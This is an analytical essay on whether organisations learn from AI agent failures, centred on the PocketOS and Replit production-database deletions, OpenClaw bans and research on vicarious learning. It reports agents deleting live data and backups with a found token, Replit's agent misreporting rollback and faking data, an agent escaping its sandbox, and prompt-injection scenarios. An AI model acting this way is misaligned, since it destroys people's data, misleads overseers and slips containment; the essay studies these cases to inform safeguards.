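- Accountability risks arise when nobody can work out what caused an error, for example because several agents handled a payment between them and each kept only part of the record.

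The agencies told organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information, and to increase an agent's access and freedom in stages. They also suggested considering whether a company could simplify or drop a repetitive task instead of giving it to an agent. They said system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval, and gave deleting critical records as one example.

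Until standards and tests improve, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. Reversibility means being able to undo an agent's actions. A company that followed this advice might have its agent archive old records instead of deleting them, and pay to store them.

All this would have helped PocketOS and Yue, but it isn't evidence that the agencies learned from them. The agencies illustrate the risks with invented scenarios and name no real incident. PocketOS lost its database only a week before the guidance came out, which left very little time to change a long document that six agencies had to agree on. The agencies could have drawn on OpenClaw's troubles in February, but they don't mention OpenClaw either.

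Much of the advice was also available before companies began banning OpenClaw. IMDA's references include a 9 December 2025 list of the ten main risks of agent applications from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security advice, and Singapore's own framework for governing agents, dated 19 January 2026. Replit's agent had deleted Jason Lemkin's database before either appeared, so that failure may have influenced them. The malicious skills and the hole in Moltbook came to light too late to influence either document.

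The gym-booking case in August shows a clearer link between a failure and official advice. It involved one consumer's pilates booking and did little harm, but it prompted ASD to publish its notice the day after the story broke. The notice linked the case to the behaviour risks in the May guidance and restated the advice.

ASD also used the case to reach a wider audience. The May guidance was mainly for governments and organisations that build or run agents, while the August notice also addressed individuals, and companies whose websites other people's agents might visit. An early failure can therefore be useful even if it teaches experts nothing, because they can repeat their advice while people are listening. The notice does not show whether any company took the advice.

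### A ban on one product

In June, four months after Naver restricted OpenClaw, Anthropic (2026) announced that Naver had deployed Claude Code, an agent that writes code and runs commands, across its entire engineering organisation, and that thousands of engineers were using it. Anthropic makes Claude Code and was advertising its success in Korea, but Naver had clearly not turned against agents.

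Meta looks similar. CTech, an Israeli technology news site, citing The Wall Street Journal, describes personal agents such as "My Claw" that run on Meta employees' own computers. The agents can read chats, email and work files, and communicate with colleagues or colleagues' agents. OpenClaw was worrying because it had much the same kind of access.

A careful company can have good reasons to ban one agent and adopt another. Microsoft points out that somebody maintains and updates a managed service centrally, whereas an organisation that runs OpenClaw itself is responsible for the machine, the add-ons and the agent's saved memory. A commercial supplier can also sign a contract and take responsibility for faults. On this reading, Naver correctly learned to avoid a hobby project with weak security and buy a product with support.

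But PocketOS was also using a commercial product, Cursor, and the agent still found a powerful key. Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain how Naver manages such keys or which commands need approval. Naver's ban protects it from malicious OpenClaw skills but doesn't show whether the company could avoid what happened to PocketOS.

CloudOne Digital's reasons for banning OpenClaw raise the same difficulty. It objected that OpenClaw can connect to email, read and write files, run commands and install extensions, but most useful agents can do most of these things. A company that applied this objection to all agents would have to restrict almost every one it uses, or at least decide what makes some of them acceptable. If it applies the objection only to OpenClaw, it has learned little about agents in general.

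Banning OpenClaw in February also caused little disruption, because the software was about three months old and few companies can have had official work that depended on it. Restricting Claude Code at Naver now would slow down thousands of engineers. A company's willingness to accept such a slowdown would be much better evidence of caution than a ban on a tool it had never approved.

Companies were also under pressure to adopt agents. In mid-March, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a conference that "every single company" needed an OpenClaw strategy, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* (2026). Nvidia had just launched NemoClaw, a set of services that it says make OpenClaw safer and more reliable. BCG, a consultancy, presents Huang's remark as a warning about security, while Axios treats it as a sign of the excitement around agents. An executive could have taken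 it either way, and many probably concluded that they needed to adopt some agent soon, but not the one in the news.

### Staff who use it anyway

In *Why companies shouldn’t ban OpenClaw*, Glaser argues that employees will run agents even if their company forbids it, and that a ban only hides what they learn. If so, a ban could make a company less safe. An employee who secretly runs OpenClaw on a work laptop won't ask the security team how to set it up, and may not report problems.

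Some employees certainly use OpenClaw without approval, but most of the evidence on how common this is comes from people who sell a solution. VentureBeat's *What the OpenClaw moment means for enterprises* quotes Pukar Hamal, who runs the security firm SecurityPal, saying that it is happening at almost every organisation. Speedscale's *Why Your Company Will Be Running OpenClaw Next Year* says that 22% of "enterprise customers" have employees running OpenClaw without approval. Speedscale, a software company, credits the figure to the security firm Permiso, but its origin is uncertain.

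Even if the 22% is right, it counts companies, not people. Among 100 companies with 1,000 employees each, the figure would be 22% if 22 companies had one OpenClaw user each, even though only 22 of the 100,000 employees would be using it. But a single user can cause an incident if that person is an engineer with access to the production system.

Neither figure shows that bans cause shadow use. Showing that would require comparing companies that banned OpenClaw with similar companies that didn't, or measuring use before and after a ban. Some use clearly came before the bans, since CloudOne Digital and several Chinese state bodies told staff who had already installed OpenClaw to report it, presumably because they thought some had. The bans can't have caused those installations, and may have led staff to remove some of them.

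How well a ban works depends largely on why people install OpenClaw. Stephen Robnett of BCG worries about employees who don't know the risks and give it broad permissions on a work device. A clear ban that explains the risks should help with them. Glaser's argument applies better to enthusiasts who know the risks and think the benefits are worth it. They are also the most likely to get round a technical block.

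Supporters of restrictions reply that a company can offer these enthusiasts an official trial. McKerchar warns that staff often ignore a policy that refuses new tools without offering alternatives, and recommends a list of approved AI tools and a proper way for people to experiment. Constellation Research's *AI Forum 2026* reports similar advice from Sandy Carter, an executive at Unstoppable Domains, who wants companies to try OpenClaw but keep it isolated.

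United Nations University's *From laptop to organization* describes how one team built such a route. Each user gets an isolated workspace with its own web browser, so a malicious site can't reach the user's computer. Users add their own keys for AI models and messaging services through a central page, which never displays a key after it's entered. Another layer of software is meant to stop prompt injection from reaching those keys. This takes far more work than sending out a notice, and a small company might not have anyone who could do it.

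Isolating an agent during a trial also makes it less useful, and better engineering can't entirely fix this. Someone who installs OpenClaw to deal with their email gets little from a copy that isn't allowed to see their email. McKerchar doubts that even organisations with deep experience of AI and security can make OpenClaw safe and still get much useful work out of it. IMDA describes the same trade-off between safety and helpfulness.

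The trial is therefore likely to satisfy people who are curious about agents, and it lets the security team watch one fail where it can do little damage. It will be less useful to an employee who wants to work faster. That employee needs an approved agent with access to real files and accounts, and once the company provides one, separate credentials and enforced approval matter much more than in the trial.

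## The view that companies dismiss these failures as amateur error

Separate credentials and enforced approval cost money and slow people down, so a company will introduce them only if it thinks it could suffer the same failures as a hobbyist. Sceptics doubt that most companies think so. They expect that a security manager who reads about PocketOS will blame beginner's mistakes at a small company and change nothing.

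Nobody seems to have surveyed companies about how they reacted to particular agent failures. The best evidence of this dismissive attitude is what programmers and trade journalists wrote when the Replit and PocketOS stories broke. Most of the programmers were anonymous and spoke only for themselves, so their comments show that the attitude exists but not how many companies share it.

### Blaming the user

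The Stack, a technology news site, called Jason Lemkin's work on Replit a "swiftly created pet project" and doubted that its database counted as production. The site also suggested that he hadn't read the manual. Replit's quick-start guide explained that a rollback also reverses database changes, but Lemkin seemed to believe the agent when it told him otherwise.

Readers of Slashdot's *Replit Wiped Production Database, Faked Data to Cover Bugs, SaaStr Founder Says* were ruder. One comment, which other readers voted up to the site's top score, proposed the headline "Stupid Man Plays with AI Vibe Coding and loses Data. No one cares." (Vibe coding means having an AI write a program and using the result without checking it closely.) The commenter also bet that Lemkin had no backups, although the rollback had worked, according to Slashdot's summary. A calmer commenter, who had spent 33 years at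 a state transport agency, recalled that separate teams there had developed, tested and run the software, which was sometimes slow but produced far fewer bugs than putting an app straight into production.

Jer Crane, posting as jeremyccrane, got similar treatment in April 2026. His post, *An AI agent deleted our production database. The agent's confession is below*, drew about 400 comments in six hours on Hacker News, a forum for programmers. One commenter said the title should have been "I deleted our production database using AI". Another saw the incident as just a modern version of an engineer typing a delete command into the wrong window. Others cited the 3-2-1 rule for backups, which calls for three copies of the data on two kinds of storage, with one copy off-site. Several were annoyed that Crane listed the faults of Cursor and Railway at length and hardly any of his own. Rentier Digital's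 *An AI Deleted His Database in 9 Seconds* argues that he skipped five practices that have been standard for 30 years, and that no serious team would give even a brilliant new employee that much power over its live system.

Critics say that the user gave an agent access to a live system, kept no separate backup and misunderstood the tool. The last charge is weaker than the others, at least against Lemkin. Vanlightly points out in *Remediation* that Lemkin went against the agent's advice and did the rollback himself. Replit didn't blame him. According to Fortune (2025), its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. Masad had a commercial reason to be gracious, but Replit later added a separate test database, which suggests that the company saw a fault in its product.

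### When the critics are right

A firm with separate test systems, tested backups and limited credentials is less exposed to this kind of failure. A startup's agent might, for example, attempt a wrong deletion once in 1,000 tasks. If it has a key that lets the deletion succeed half the time, and half of those deletions destroy data that nobody can restore, the startup loses data for good once in 4,000 tasks. At a large firm, the same agent might have such a key 1% of the time, and the backups might fail 2% of the time. The firm would then lose data for good once in five million tasks, 1,250 times less often than the startup. With odds like these, a manager who reads about PocketOS and moves on to a more pressing risk is being sensible.

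However, the firm gets its figure by multiplying 1% by 2%, which is correct only if the two protections fail independently. At PocketOS they didn't, because the command that deleted the data appeared to delete the backups too. If the key that the firm's agent finds also controls the backups, the firm will lose data once in 100,000 tasks, 50 times as often as it expects.

A large firm may also give its agents far more work. The startup in this example would expect two or three permanent losses a year at 10,000 tasks. The firm, at ten million, would expect two even if its protections work independently, and 100 if the same key opens the backups. All these numbers are made up, but they illustrate how a firm can be much safer per task and still have about as many permanent losses.

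Hiring professionals doesn't eliminate user error either. If a careful engineer leaves a powerful key in the wrong file once every 50 years, a firm with 5,000 engineers will have 100 misplaced keys after a year unless someone finds and removes them. Amazon has blamed user error for an outage that involved its own coding agent. A commenter on jeremyccrane's thread described a useful rule from incident reviews at their company: staff had to assume they would be just as careless tomorrow, so nobody could propose "be more careful next time" as a remedy. Under that rule, reviewers who find that the user made a mistake still have to work out what would have stopped it from doing damage.

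### Distancing through differencing

Richard Cook and David Woods, who studied accidents in complex systems, described a habit they called distancing through differencing. People reviewing an accident elsewhere focus on how the place, staff and circumstances differ, or seem to differ, from their own, and overlook the causes common to both places.

Their example was a chemical fire at a large high-technology factory. It broke out in a clean room while staff were maintaining a machine, and automatic safety systems put it out. The organisation was effective by almost any standard, but its managers, safety officers and workers still took a narrow view of the warning. Being well run therefore doesn't protect an organisation from this habit, and may even encourage it, since a well-run organisation can list more real differences between itself and the one that had the accident.

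A list of such differences can be accurate and still mislead. A bank can truthfully say that it isn't a startup, that it doesn't host anything at Railway and that its chief executive doesn't write code. None of these differences would have stopped PocketOS's agent from finding and using a key. A difference is relevant only if it would have stopped the chain of events at some point, as a backup in a separate account would have and a larger headcount would not.

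Stupidity is the least useful difference a reader can cite between themselves and the victim of a failure. Nearly every reader will believe they are smarter than the victim, and nobody can check that the way they could check whether a backup exists.

### Crane's reply

Crane expected people to call him an amateur and answered them in his original post. PocketOS was running the most expensive version of a leading model in one of the best-known coding tools, and he had written explicit safety rules into the project. He wrote that this set-up was "exactly what these vendors tell developers to do". Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* similarly describes the combination of Cursor and Claude as effectively an industry standard.

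He also denies that this was vibe coding. Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, an interview published by IBM, describes him as an experienced developer. Clauday's *Cursor + Opus 4.6 wiped a production database in 9 seconds* adds that he reviewed every line, tested everything and kept separate keys for the test and live systems. Clauday, a news aggregator, doesn't seem to have checked these claims independently. If they're true, PocketOS already had several of the controls that a large firm would cite as proof that it was different.

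Crane's reply is a good answer to the claim that a better model or a more professional developer would have prevented the deletion, but it is weaker on backups. By his own account, Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and he had no recent copy anywhere else. No supplier had advised him to rely on one company for both the data and the backups.

Crane and his critics are each partly right about the access token. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full power over the account. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that customers could already limit a token to one project, or to one environment within it, such as the test copy. But he concedes that Railway didn't make this choice obvious, and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required.

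A narrower token might not have prevented the deletion at PocketOS. Crane needed the token to manage web domains, presumably including those of the live service. The project tokens Abdelwahab describes limit where a token works, but he mentions no way to limit it to one kind of task, such as changing domains. So a token for the live environment would probably still have let the agent delete the live database.

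Crane told Aquino that people built their digital systems and security practices around humans, and that these practices aren't ready for computers that make decisions in split seconds. Crane has an obvious interest in blaming the whole industry, but a large firm should take his point seriously because many of its own controls also assume a human user.

### When risky practice keeps working

A company can also become complacent because its own agents have caused no trouble, even if it doesn't dismiss anybody else's failures. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the normalisation of deviance in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. A rubber seal in one of its booster rockets had failed in cold weather. Engineers had found damage to these seals after earlier flights. The design didn't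 allow for any damage, but the shuttles had come back safely, so engineers and managers repeatedly judged the damage acceptable, and each decision made the next one easier.

Vaughan found that the people involved mostly followed NASA's procedures for reviewing and accepting risks, though people often retell this as a story about ignoring the rules. Her finding is more worrying for a large company, because it suggests that formal procedures can make a risk seem normal just as effectively as a founder's impatience can. For example, a bank might do a proper risk assessment and then let one urgent project run an agent without human approval. If nothing goes wrong, the next team can cite that assessment as a precedent, even if its own agent has far more access.

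Luu, in *Normalization of deviance*, had already applied the idea to software companies, where employees describe things that horrify outsiders as perfectly normal. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, extended it to AI agents in December 2025 in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red. He argues that because a language model's output is unreliable, other software should check it before it can affect anything. Many companies instead let the output trigger actions directly. When this goes well, they reduce human oversight because "it worked last time". They intend each shortcut to be temporary, but it becomes the new baseline, and eventually nobody remembers what the safeguard was for.

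Rehberger thinks that competition speeds this up, and that both suppliers and their customers do it. Suppliers warn users that an agent might compromise their computers, but keep promoting the agent.

A clean record is evidence of safety, but weaker evidence than it seems. If an agent causes a disaster once in 1,000 tasks on average, about 37% of the teams that run 1,000 tasks will see no disaster (0.999 to the power of 1,000). Those teams will be the most relaxed about removing safeguards, although their agents are no safer than anyone else's. A clean record is even weaker evidence that an agent can resist prompt injection, because attackers may not have tried yet.

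Relaxing a control can be reasonable, though. A team that has run 100,000 similar tasks without trouble has good reason to believe the failure rate is well below one in 1,000, and paying someone to check every task would have been expensive. The mistake is to rely on that record in a more dangerous situation. Summer Yue's trouble-free weeks with a small practice inbox, for instance, gave her little evidence about her real one.

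Simon Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", responded to Rehberger's essay within days. He wondered whether anybody would care about the danger without a headline-grabbing attack that caused real economic harm. A month later, in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison (2026) predicted a "Challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents within a year. He said that many people, himself included, gave these agents almost complete control of their computers and felt reassured each time nothing bad happened. In the worst version he could think of, planted text makes an agent copy that text into software packages its user can edit. Other people install the packages, and their agents do the same.

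Willison admits that he predicts a headline-grabbing prompt injection attack every six months and that it hasn't happened. He repeated the Challenger prediction in a later podcast interview, excerpted by StationLM, and said that people were using these systems in "increasingly unsafe ways". The closest thing so far may be an incident in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke out of its sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running code, and attacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Willison called the attack very sophisticated, but it was an accident at an AI developer, and he had been warning about ordinary users who have so far been lucky. Repeated warnings that don't come true may also make people more complacent.

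If, as Willison fears, people respond only to a catastrophe, they will learn very little from small failures like Lemkin's and Crane's, contrary to what the optimists expect. NASA's history suggests that even a catastrophe may not be enough. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, because of a strike by insulating foam, which had hit shuttles on many earlier flights without destroying one. The investigators found that the organisational causes were similar to those of the Challenger accident.

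### PocketOS's failure at a large firm

Crane and Railway both described the causes of the PocketOS deletion in detail, so we can consider whether a typical large firm's controls would have helped with each one. The answers below are judgements, because firms differ and nobody has tested this.

| Cause at PocketOS | Typical control at a large firm | Would it have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tried to fix a credential problem by deleting storage | Written rules for the agent | No; PocketOS had these |
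| A powerful token was in an unrelated file on the user's machine | A central store for keys, and software that searches shared code for stray ones | Sometimes; an old key on a laptop is easy to miss |
| The token could delete live data | Permissions that match each job, with regular reviews | Often, if the review covers that token |
| Test and live storage had the same name | Separate accounts for test and live systems | Usually, unless the agent can find a key to the live account |
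| Railway carried out the deletion at once | A lock against deleting important databases, and approval for changes | The lock would help; the approval process might not cover a single command |
| The backups seemed to disappear with the data | Backups in a separate account, with practice restores | Yes, by limiting the loss |

The controls on tokens and storage help more when the firm applies them thoroughly. A firm can check this by logging in to the test environment with the agent's access, searching for keys as the agent did, and trying whether any of them gives access to the live system.

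The fifth cause is the easiest to overlook. According to Abdelwahab, Railway gave customers 48 hours to change their minds when they deleted a volume through its website, but deleted the volume immediately when a program sent the same command directly. Railway had always handled automated tools this way, and added the delay for them only after the PocketOS case. A large firm may have the same gap if its warnings and waiting periods appear only on the screens that people use.

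The large firm's greatest advantage is its backups. Railway eventually recovered everything from copies it stored elsewhere, but until then PocketOS had only its three-month-old backup. A firm with its own nightly backups would probably have been running again within hours, with at most a day's bookings missing. But a car rental company that takes 90 times as many bookings as PocketOS's customers would lose as many in that one day as they take in about three months.

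## What other industries show about learning from someone else's failure

Programmers' comments about PocketOS show how people talk about a stranger's mistake, but not what their employers did afterwards. Other industries offer better evidence because banks, airlines, space agencies and hospitals have recorded their failures for decades, so researchers can check whether an organisation does better after others have failed. None of this research concerns AI agents, and most of it compares organisations that do the same kind of work. A bank may find it harder to learn from a software startup than from another bank.

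### Signs that organisations learn from each other

A data breach at another company is probably the closest parallel to a failure of someone else's agent. In *The Role of Peer Events in Corporate Governance*, Ashraf (2022) studied companies that had not been breached themselves but had a peer that was. These companies later had fewer material weaknesses and were more likely to have a cyber security expert in top management. Material weaknesses are flaws in internal controls serious enough to let a major error into a company's accounts. The drop in weaknesses held when Ashraf counted only those related to IT.

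This gives the optimists some support, because appointing an executive or repairing a control takes money and effort. But Ashraf measured reported weaknesses, not later breaches, and a company can report fewer weaknesses just because its auditors found fewer. The link was also stronger for some breaches, companies and boards than for others.

Evidence from transport is similar. *Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors* (Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet, 2018), a review of research on individuals, teams and organisations, reports that airlines learned from other airlines' accidents as well as their own. Railways that had more accidents than their peers learned more from those peers than from their own record, perhaps because a company that compares badly has a reason to look at what others do.

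Companies may need a very clear result before they react, though. In a study described by Stanford University, Pamela Haunschild and Anne Miner examined 539 acquisitions between 1988 and 1993. They found that companies choosing a bank for a takeover were influenced by how other companies had fared with it, but only when those results were extremely clear. Some still picked banks associated with expensive deals, which Haunschild attributed to those banks being well known and successful. A company might similarly keep using a famous supplier's agent after reading bad stories about it.

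### Neighbours, colleagues and strangers

Kim and Miner (2007), in *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*, asked whether American commercial banks were more likely to survive after other institutions had got into trouble. Trouble in a bank's own local market improved its chances of survival more than trouble far away, whether the troubled institution was another bank or a thrift, a type of savings institution that belongs to a separate industry. So lessons can cross from one industry to a related one, but they seem to become less useful with distance. Kim and Miner argue that this is because nearby failures are easier to find out about and their lessons are easier to apply.

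Distance is harder to define for software, since anyone can read about PocketOS. Sharing a supplier may be the nearest equivalent to sharing a local market. By that measure, PocketOS is close to a company of any size that lets Cursor work with live credentials, and far from one that uses neither Cursor nor a similar tool.

*Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure* (KC, Staats and Gino, 2013) measured the same thing among heart surgeons, using 6,516 operations that 71 surgeons in Massachusetts performed between October 1999 and September 2009. All the operations used a new technique, bypass surgery on a beating heart. An operation counted as a failure if the patient died in hospital. The study estimated how the risk of death depended on the surgeon's own earlier successes and failures and on those of other surgeons at the same hospital, adjusting for the patient's health, the date,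 and lasting differences between surgeons and between hospitals.

The effects below are for an increase of one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the numbers in the data typically vary.

| Earlier experience | Effect on a surgeon's later results |
|---|---|
| More of the surgeon's own failures | 76% worse |
| More of the surgeon's own successes | 46% better |
| More failures by colleagues at the same hospital | 37.5% better |
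| More successes by colleagues at the same hospital | No clear effect |
| Successes and failures at other hospitals | No clear effect |

The figure for colleagues' failures is uncertain. Only about 200 patients, or about 3%, died, and the result is statistically significant only at the loosest of the usual thresholds.

For a large company reading about a startup's failure, the most relevant finding is that surgeons showed no detectable learning from deaths at other hospitals. A startup is at best like another hospital, while colleagues at the same hospital are like another team in the same company. But KC and colleagues had no record of what the surgeons had heard about one another. The surgeons may have learned nothing from deaths elsewhere because the news never reached them, whereas news of PocketOS's failure did reach other companies.

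Later research complicates the finding about surgeons' own failures. Davis, in *Tepper School Study Finds Not All Failures Lead to Learning*, describes a study of more than 300 heart surgeons at 133 Californian hospitals between 2003 and 2018. The surgeons' results improved as their failures accumulated, up to a point, and then got worse. The researchers think that each failure gives a surgeon more to learn from but also reduces the motivation to learn. The turning point came later for surgeons with elite training or certified expertise.

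People can also carry lessons from one organisation to another. *Is This Time Different?* (Yu, 2017) studied American bank chief executives who had worked during the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, when many thrifts failed. Those who had worked in states with more failures later ran banks that were less likely to fail and posed less risk to the financial system. A large company could perhaps learn from PocketOS by hiring someone who has lived through something similar. However, cautious banks may have preferred to appoint chief executives with this background, in which case the executives learned less from the crisis than it seems.

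Direct experience may also help companies learn from others' failures. *An Advantage of Newness*, a study of American commercial banks, found that the share of learning from others that came through a bank's own operations was twice as large for new banks as for established ones. This suggests that newcomers often make sense of others' experience by doing the work themselves, though it doesn't mean new banks learned more in total. A large company is established in its own business but new to agents, so its engineers may not fully understand the PocketOS deletion until they have watched an agent search for a key in a test environment.

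### A flaw in the usual method

*Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010), the best-known study of failure in this field, examined organisations that launch satellites and spacecraft into orbit. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, the study covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 failed. Organisations that had suffered failures were less likely to fail later than those that had not. After a year, organisations retained 89% of what they had learned from failures, compared with 34% of what they had learned from successes. At those rates, they would retain about 70% of the lessons from failures after three years, but only 4% of the lessons from successes.

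These figures describe what organisations learn from their own experience. But *Learning from others' failures* (Bledow, Carette and colleagues, 2017) also cites the study as evidence that organisations learn more from others' failures than from others' successes.

Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, found a serious problem with the method behind much of this research. Researchers typically count an organisation's successes and failures before each attempt, then check whether these counts predict how the attempt turns out. Bennett and Snyder tested this method on simulated data in which every attempt had the same 1% chance of failure, so there was no learning to detect. The method should have produced false positives in about 5% of runs, but it did so in about half.

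An example shows part of the reason. Every launch between an organisation's third and fourth failures is, by definition, a success. The count of past successes is therefore at its highest for that stretch when the fourth failure comes, so past successes seem to make failure more likely. The calculation offsets this by making past failures seem to prevent failure, which a researcher can easily mistake for learning.

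Bennett and Snyder then studied real liver transplants in the United States. The usual method suggested that transplant centres learned from patients' deaths, but the effect was only half as large as the one the method produced from random data. They also used a method that had passed their tests on invented data to check whether a death within a day of surgery changed the risk of death for the centre's next patient. In about 111,600 transplants between 1989 and 2011, the next patient's risk, if anything, rose by about 0.7 percentage points from a little over 1%, though this estimate is rough. Earlier deaths among the previous ten transplants generally made no difference.

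This is evidence only against fast learning. Centres performed a transplant every nine days on average, so ten transplants took about three months. A centre that spent a year redesigning its procedures after a death would have improved too late for this test to detect. Bennett and Snyder say that their results don't refute earlier studies, whose extra controls may have reduced the problem.

Bennett and Snyder's examples of the usual method include the rocket study, the surgeon study, and work on airlines and railways. The rocket study's main result is what the flaw would produce, so it deserves less confidence than its fame suggests. The flaw would also make a surgeon's own failures look helpful, but KC and colleagues found them harmful, so the flaw can't explain that finding. Their finding about failures by a surgeon's colleagues does point in the same direction as the flaw, but Bennett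 and Snyder simulated only an organisation's own record, so it is unclear whether counts of other people's failures have the same problem.

### Disasters, near misses and repeats

Organisations appear to learn more from severe and well-publicised failures than from minor ones. In the research that Dahlin and colleagues reviewed, accidents led to larger safety improvements when they were recent, cost more or caused more injuries. Organisations also invested more in prevention, for example by laying new railway track, after accidents that drew more press coverage. Coverage spreads information about the causes and threatens a company's reputation, and it is hard to tell which effect leads to the investment.

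By this standard, near misses should teach little. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argue that people tend to treat a near miss as a success and so don't learn from it. In 2002, for example, a piece of insulating foam came off NASA's space shuttle Atlantis and damaged one of its boosters. The mission went ahead normally, and there was little investigation, according to the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). After the same kind of foam strike the following January led to the loss of Columbia, investigators went through 30,000 documents, interviewed more than 200 people and recommended 29 changes, according to strategy+business. Vinit Desai, who co-wrote the rocket study, attributes the difference to NASA having counted the Atlantis flight as a success.

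Yet Kim and Miner found that banks learned more from other banks' near-failures than from other banks' failures, though they learned equally from the near-failures and failures of thrifts. This conflicts less with Dillon and Tinsley than it seems to, because these banks, which Kim and Miner identified by their ratings, were obviously in trouble. Dahlin and colleagues add that a bank that recovers can explain what went wrong and how it was fixed, whereas a failed bank is no longer around to do so. People can therefore learn a great deal from a near miss if they recognise it as one and somebody survives to describe it.

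PocketOS fits this description well. The company got its data back and survived, and its founder published a long account. A deletion that an engineer quietly reverses within hours is much more like the Atlantis flight.

A company that recovers from one failure can also learn the wrong lesson. Kim, Kim and Miner (2009), in *Organizational Learning from Extreme Performance Experience*, studied American commercial banks founded between 1984 and 1998. A bank's own recoveries from serious trouble helped it survive only once it had accumulated enough of them, and before that point they did harm. The same was true of periods of exceptional success. Managers with only one or two cases to go on can easily credit the wrong cause. For example, a company whose hosting supplier restores a deleted database may decide that it doesn't need its own backups, when it was just lucky with its supplier.

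Dahlin and colleagues, in their review, use the term "spurious success" for a bad process that happens to end well. They think such cases help explain why some industries learn faster than others. Over the 25 years before their review, the risk of train accidents fell by 70% and the risk of dying in a car accident fell by half, but hospitals made little or no progress on preventable errors. Patients sometimes recover despite the wrong treatment and die despite the right one, so the outcome is a poor guide to whether the staff did their job properly. The same is true of AI agents, because an agent with far too much access will usually finish its task without doing damage.

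Even a clear failure may get little attention if it sounds familiar. Mitsuhashi (2012), in *Almost identical experience biases in vicarious learning*, analysed errors at Japanese companies that operate nuclear power plants. The results support the idea that managers, who cannot follow everything, learn less from an outside event when it is almost identical to one they already know about, whether at their own plant or another. This would explain how a company can repeat an error that others have already made.

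Mitsuhashi's result and the finding that banks learn most from their neighbours concern different kinds of similarity, so they don't necessarily conflict. Kim and Miner looked at how close the organisations were, and Mitsuhashi at how similar the events were. Together, they suggest that the most instructive failure would be an unfamiliar one at a familiar kind of company. News about agents often offers the opposite, such as the deletion of one founder's database in 2025 and another's in 2026. A manager who thought "Replit again" on seeing the PocketOS headline could easily have missed that this time the backups had apparently gone too.

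Not every nuclear company learned from accidents elsewhere. AIChE's *Fukushima Update* (2012) reports that TEPCO, which ran the Fukushima plant, had not adopted a key safety lesson from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States. This finding came from an investigation led by Yotaro Hatamura, an engineering professor who had compiled a database of more than 1,100 industrial accidents. TEPCO's own inquiry blamed the disaster on a larger-than-expected tsunami.

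Rocket builders have acted on a lesson and then had the same kind of failure anyway. After a wiring fault destroyed a Delta rocket in 1986, special teams inspected the wiring of existing boosters across the industry and found plenty to criticise, according to The Space Review, an online magazine about spaceflight. Engineers ran new tests on insulation and developed tools to prevent damage before launch. Twelve years later, a wiring fault destroyed another rocket.

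Such memorable stories are a poor guide to how often people forget lessons, because prevented accidents don't make the news. If the inspections after 1986 prevented five other accidents, there would be no articles about them.

### Who gets the blame

In the surgeon study, KC and colleagues predicted almost the reverse of the sceptics' argument that blaming the victim prevents learning. They started from a well-established psychological finding that people tend to blame their own failures on circumstances and other people's failures on what those people did. A surgeon who loses a patient may conclude that the patient was too ill to save. A colleague who hears about the death may think the surgeon made an avoidable mistake, and work out how to avoid it.

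This seems to conflict with distancing through differencing, in which people focus on how the victim differs from them and so learn nothing. Both can be right, because whether people learn depends on what they blame. KC and colleagues draw on psychologists who distinguish between effort, which people can control, and ability, which they generally think they can't. Blaming Jer Crane for not having a recent backup can prompt readers to check their own backups, while blaming his intelligence can't. However, KC and colleagues had no data on what the surgeons thought, so their study doesn't test this explanation.

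People can also blame a failure on the wrong cause. Dahlin and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Perrow, who reported that 70% to 80% of industrial accidents had been attributed to operator error, but that a re-examination reduced this to 30% to 40%. A company that accepts that user error caused the PocketOS failure may respond with training, when it would do better to limit what its access tokens can do.

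Companies can also draw the wrong lesson from a competitor's failure. UW–Madison's *Study: Businesses can benefit from failure* (2000) describes a review by Anne Miner and colleagues of about 50 failures and near-failures in the histories of 33 industries. Some organisations learned from the failures of others, but companies also avoided practices that were wrongly blamed for a failure. Miner suggests that a clever rival can profit by adopting those practices. Similarly, a company that bans all agents because of a badly configured one may be giving up something useful.

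How people tell the story may also matter. In an experiment by Bledow and colleagues, people took a management training course built around stories. Some heard about managers who failed and others about managers who succeeded, but both groups got the same advice. In one story, an entrepreneur wants to open an expensive coffee shop near a university. In the successful version, she pays for market research, learns that students won't pay her prices and opens in the city centre instead. In the failure version, she skips the research and the shop closes within months.

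People who heard the failure stories thought about them more and applied the advice better in a later task. The difference was greatest among those who already saw failure as a chance to learn. This suggests that a security team would benefit from describing the PocketOS deletion to engineers instead of only showing them a well-run project. But the experiment tested individuals, and an engineer who has learned the lesson may still lack the authority or budget to change anything.

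### Failures that nobody sees

Organisations can learn only from what they observe, which is usually a biased sample. Denrell (2003), in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, shows how this can make a risky practice look better than a safe one, even when it is no better on average. The organisations that people can study are the survivors, and books and the business press tend to cover the successful ones.

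In a made-up example, a hundred companies require human approval for what their agents do, and each gains £1 million a year. Another hundred require none. Half of these gain £4 million each, while the other half lose £2 million each and either close or keep quiet. Both groups gain £1 million on average. But a manager who hears only from the companies that made money will see gains of £4 million without approval and £1 million with it, and conclude that approval costs £3 million a year.

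Since most publicised agent failures come from founders and hobbyists, an executive at a large company mainly sees the successes of similar companies and the failures of very different ones. If the bank and surgeon studies are right that people learn most from failures close to them, this executive would learn most from failures at similar companies, which are the least likely to become public.

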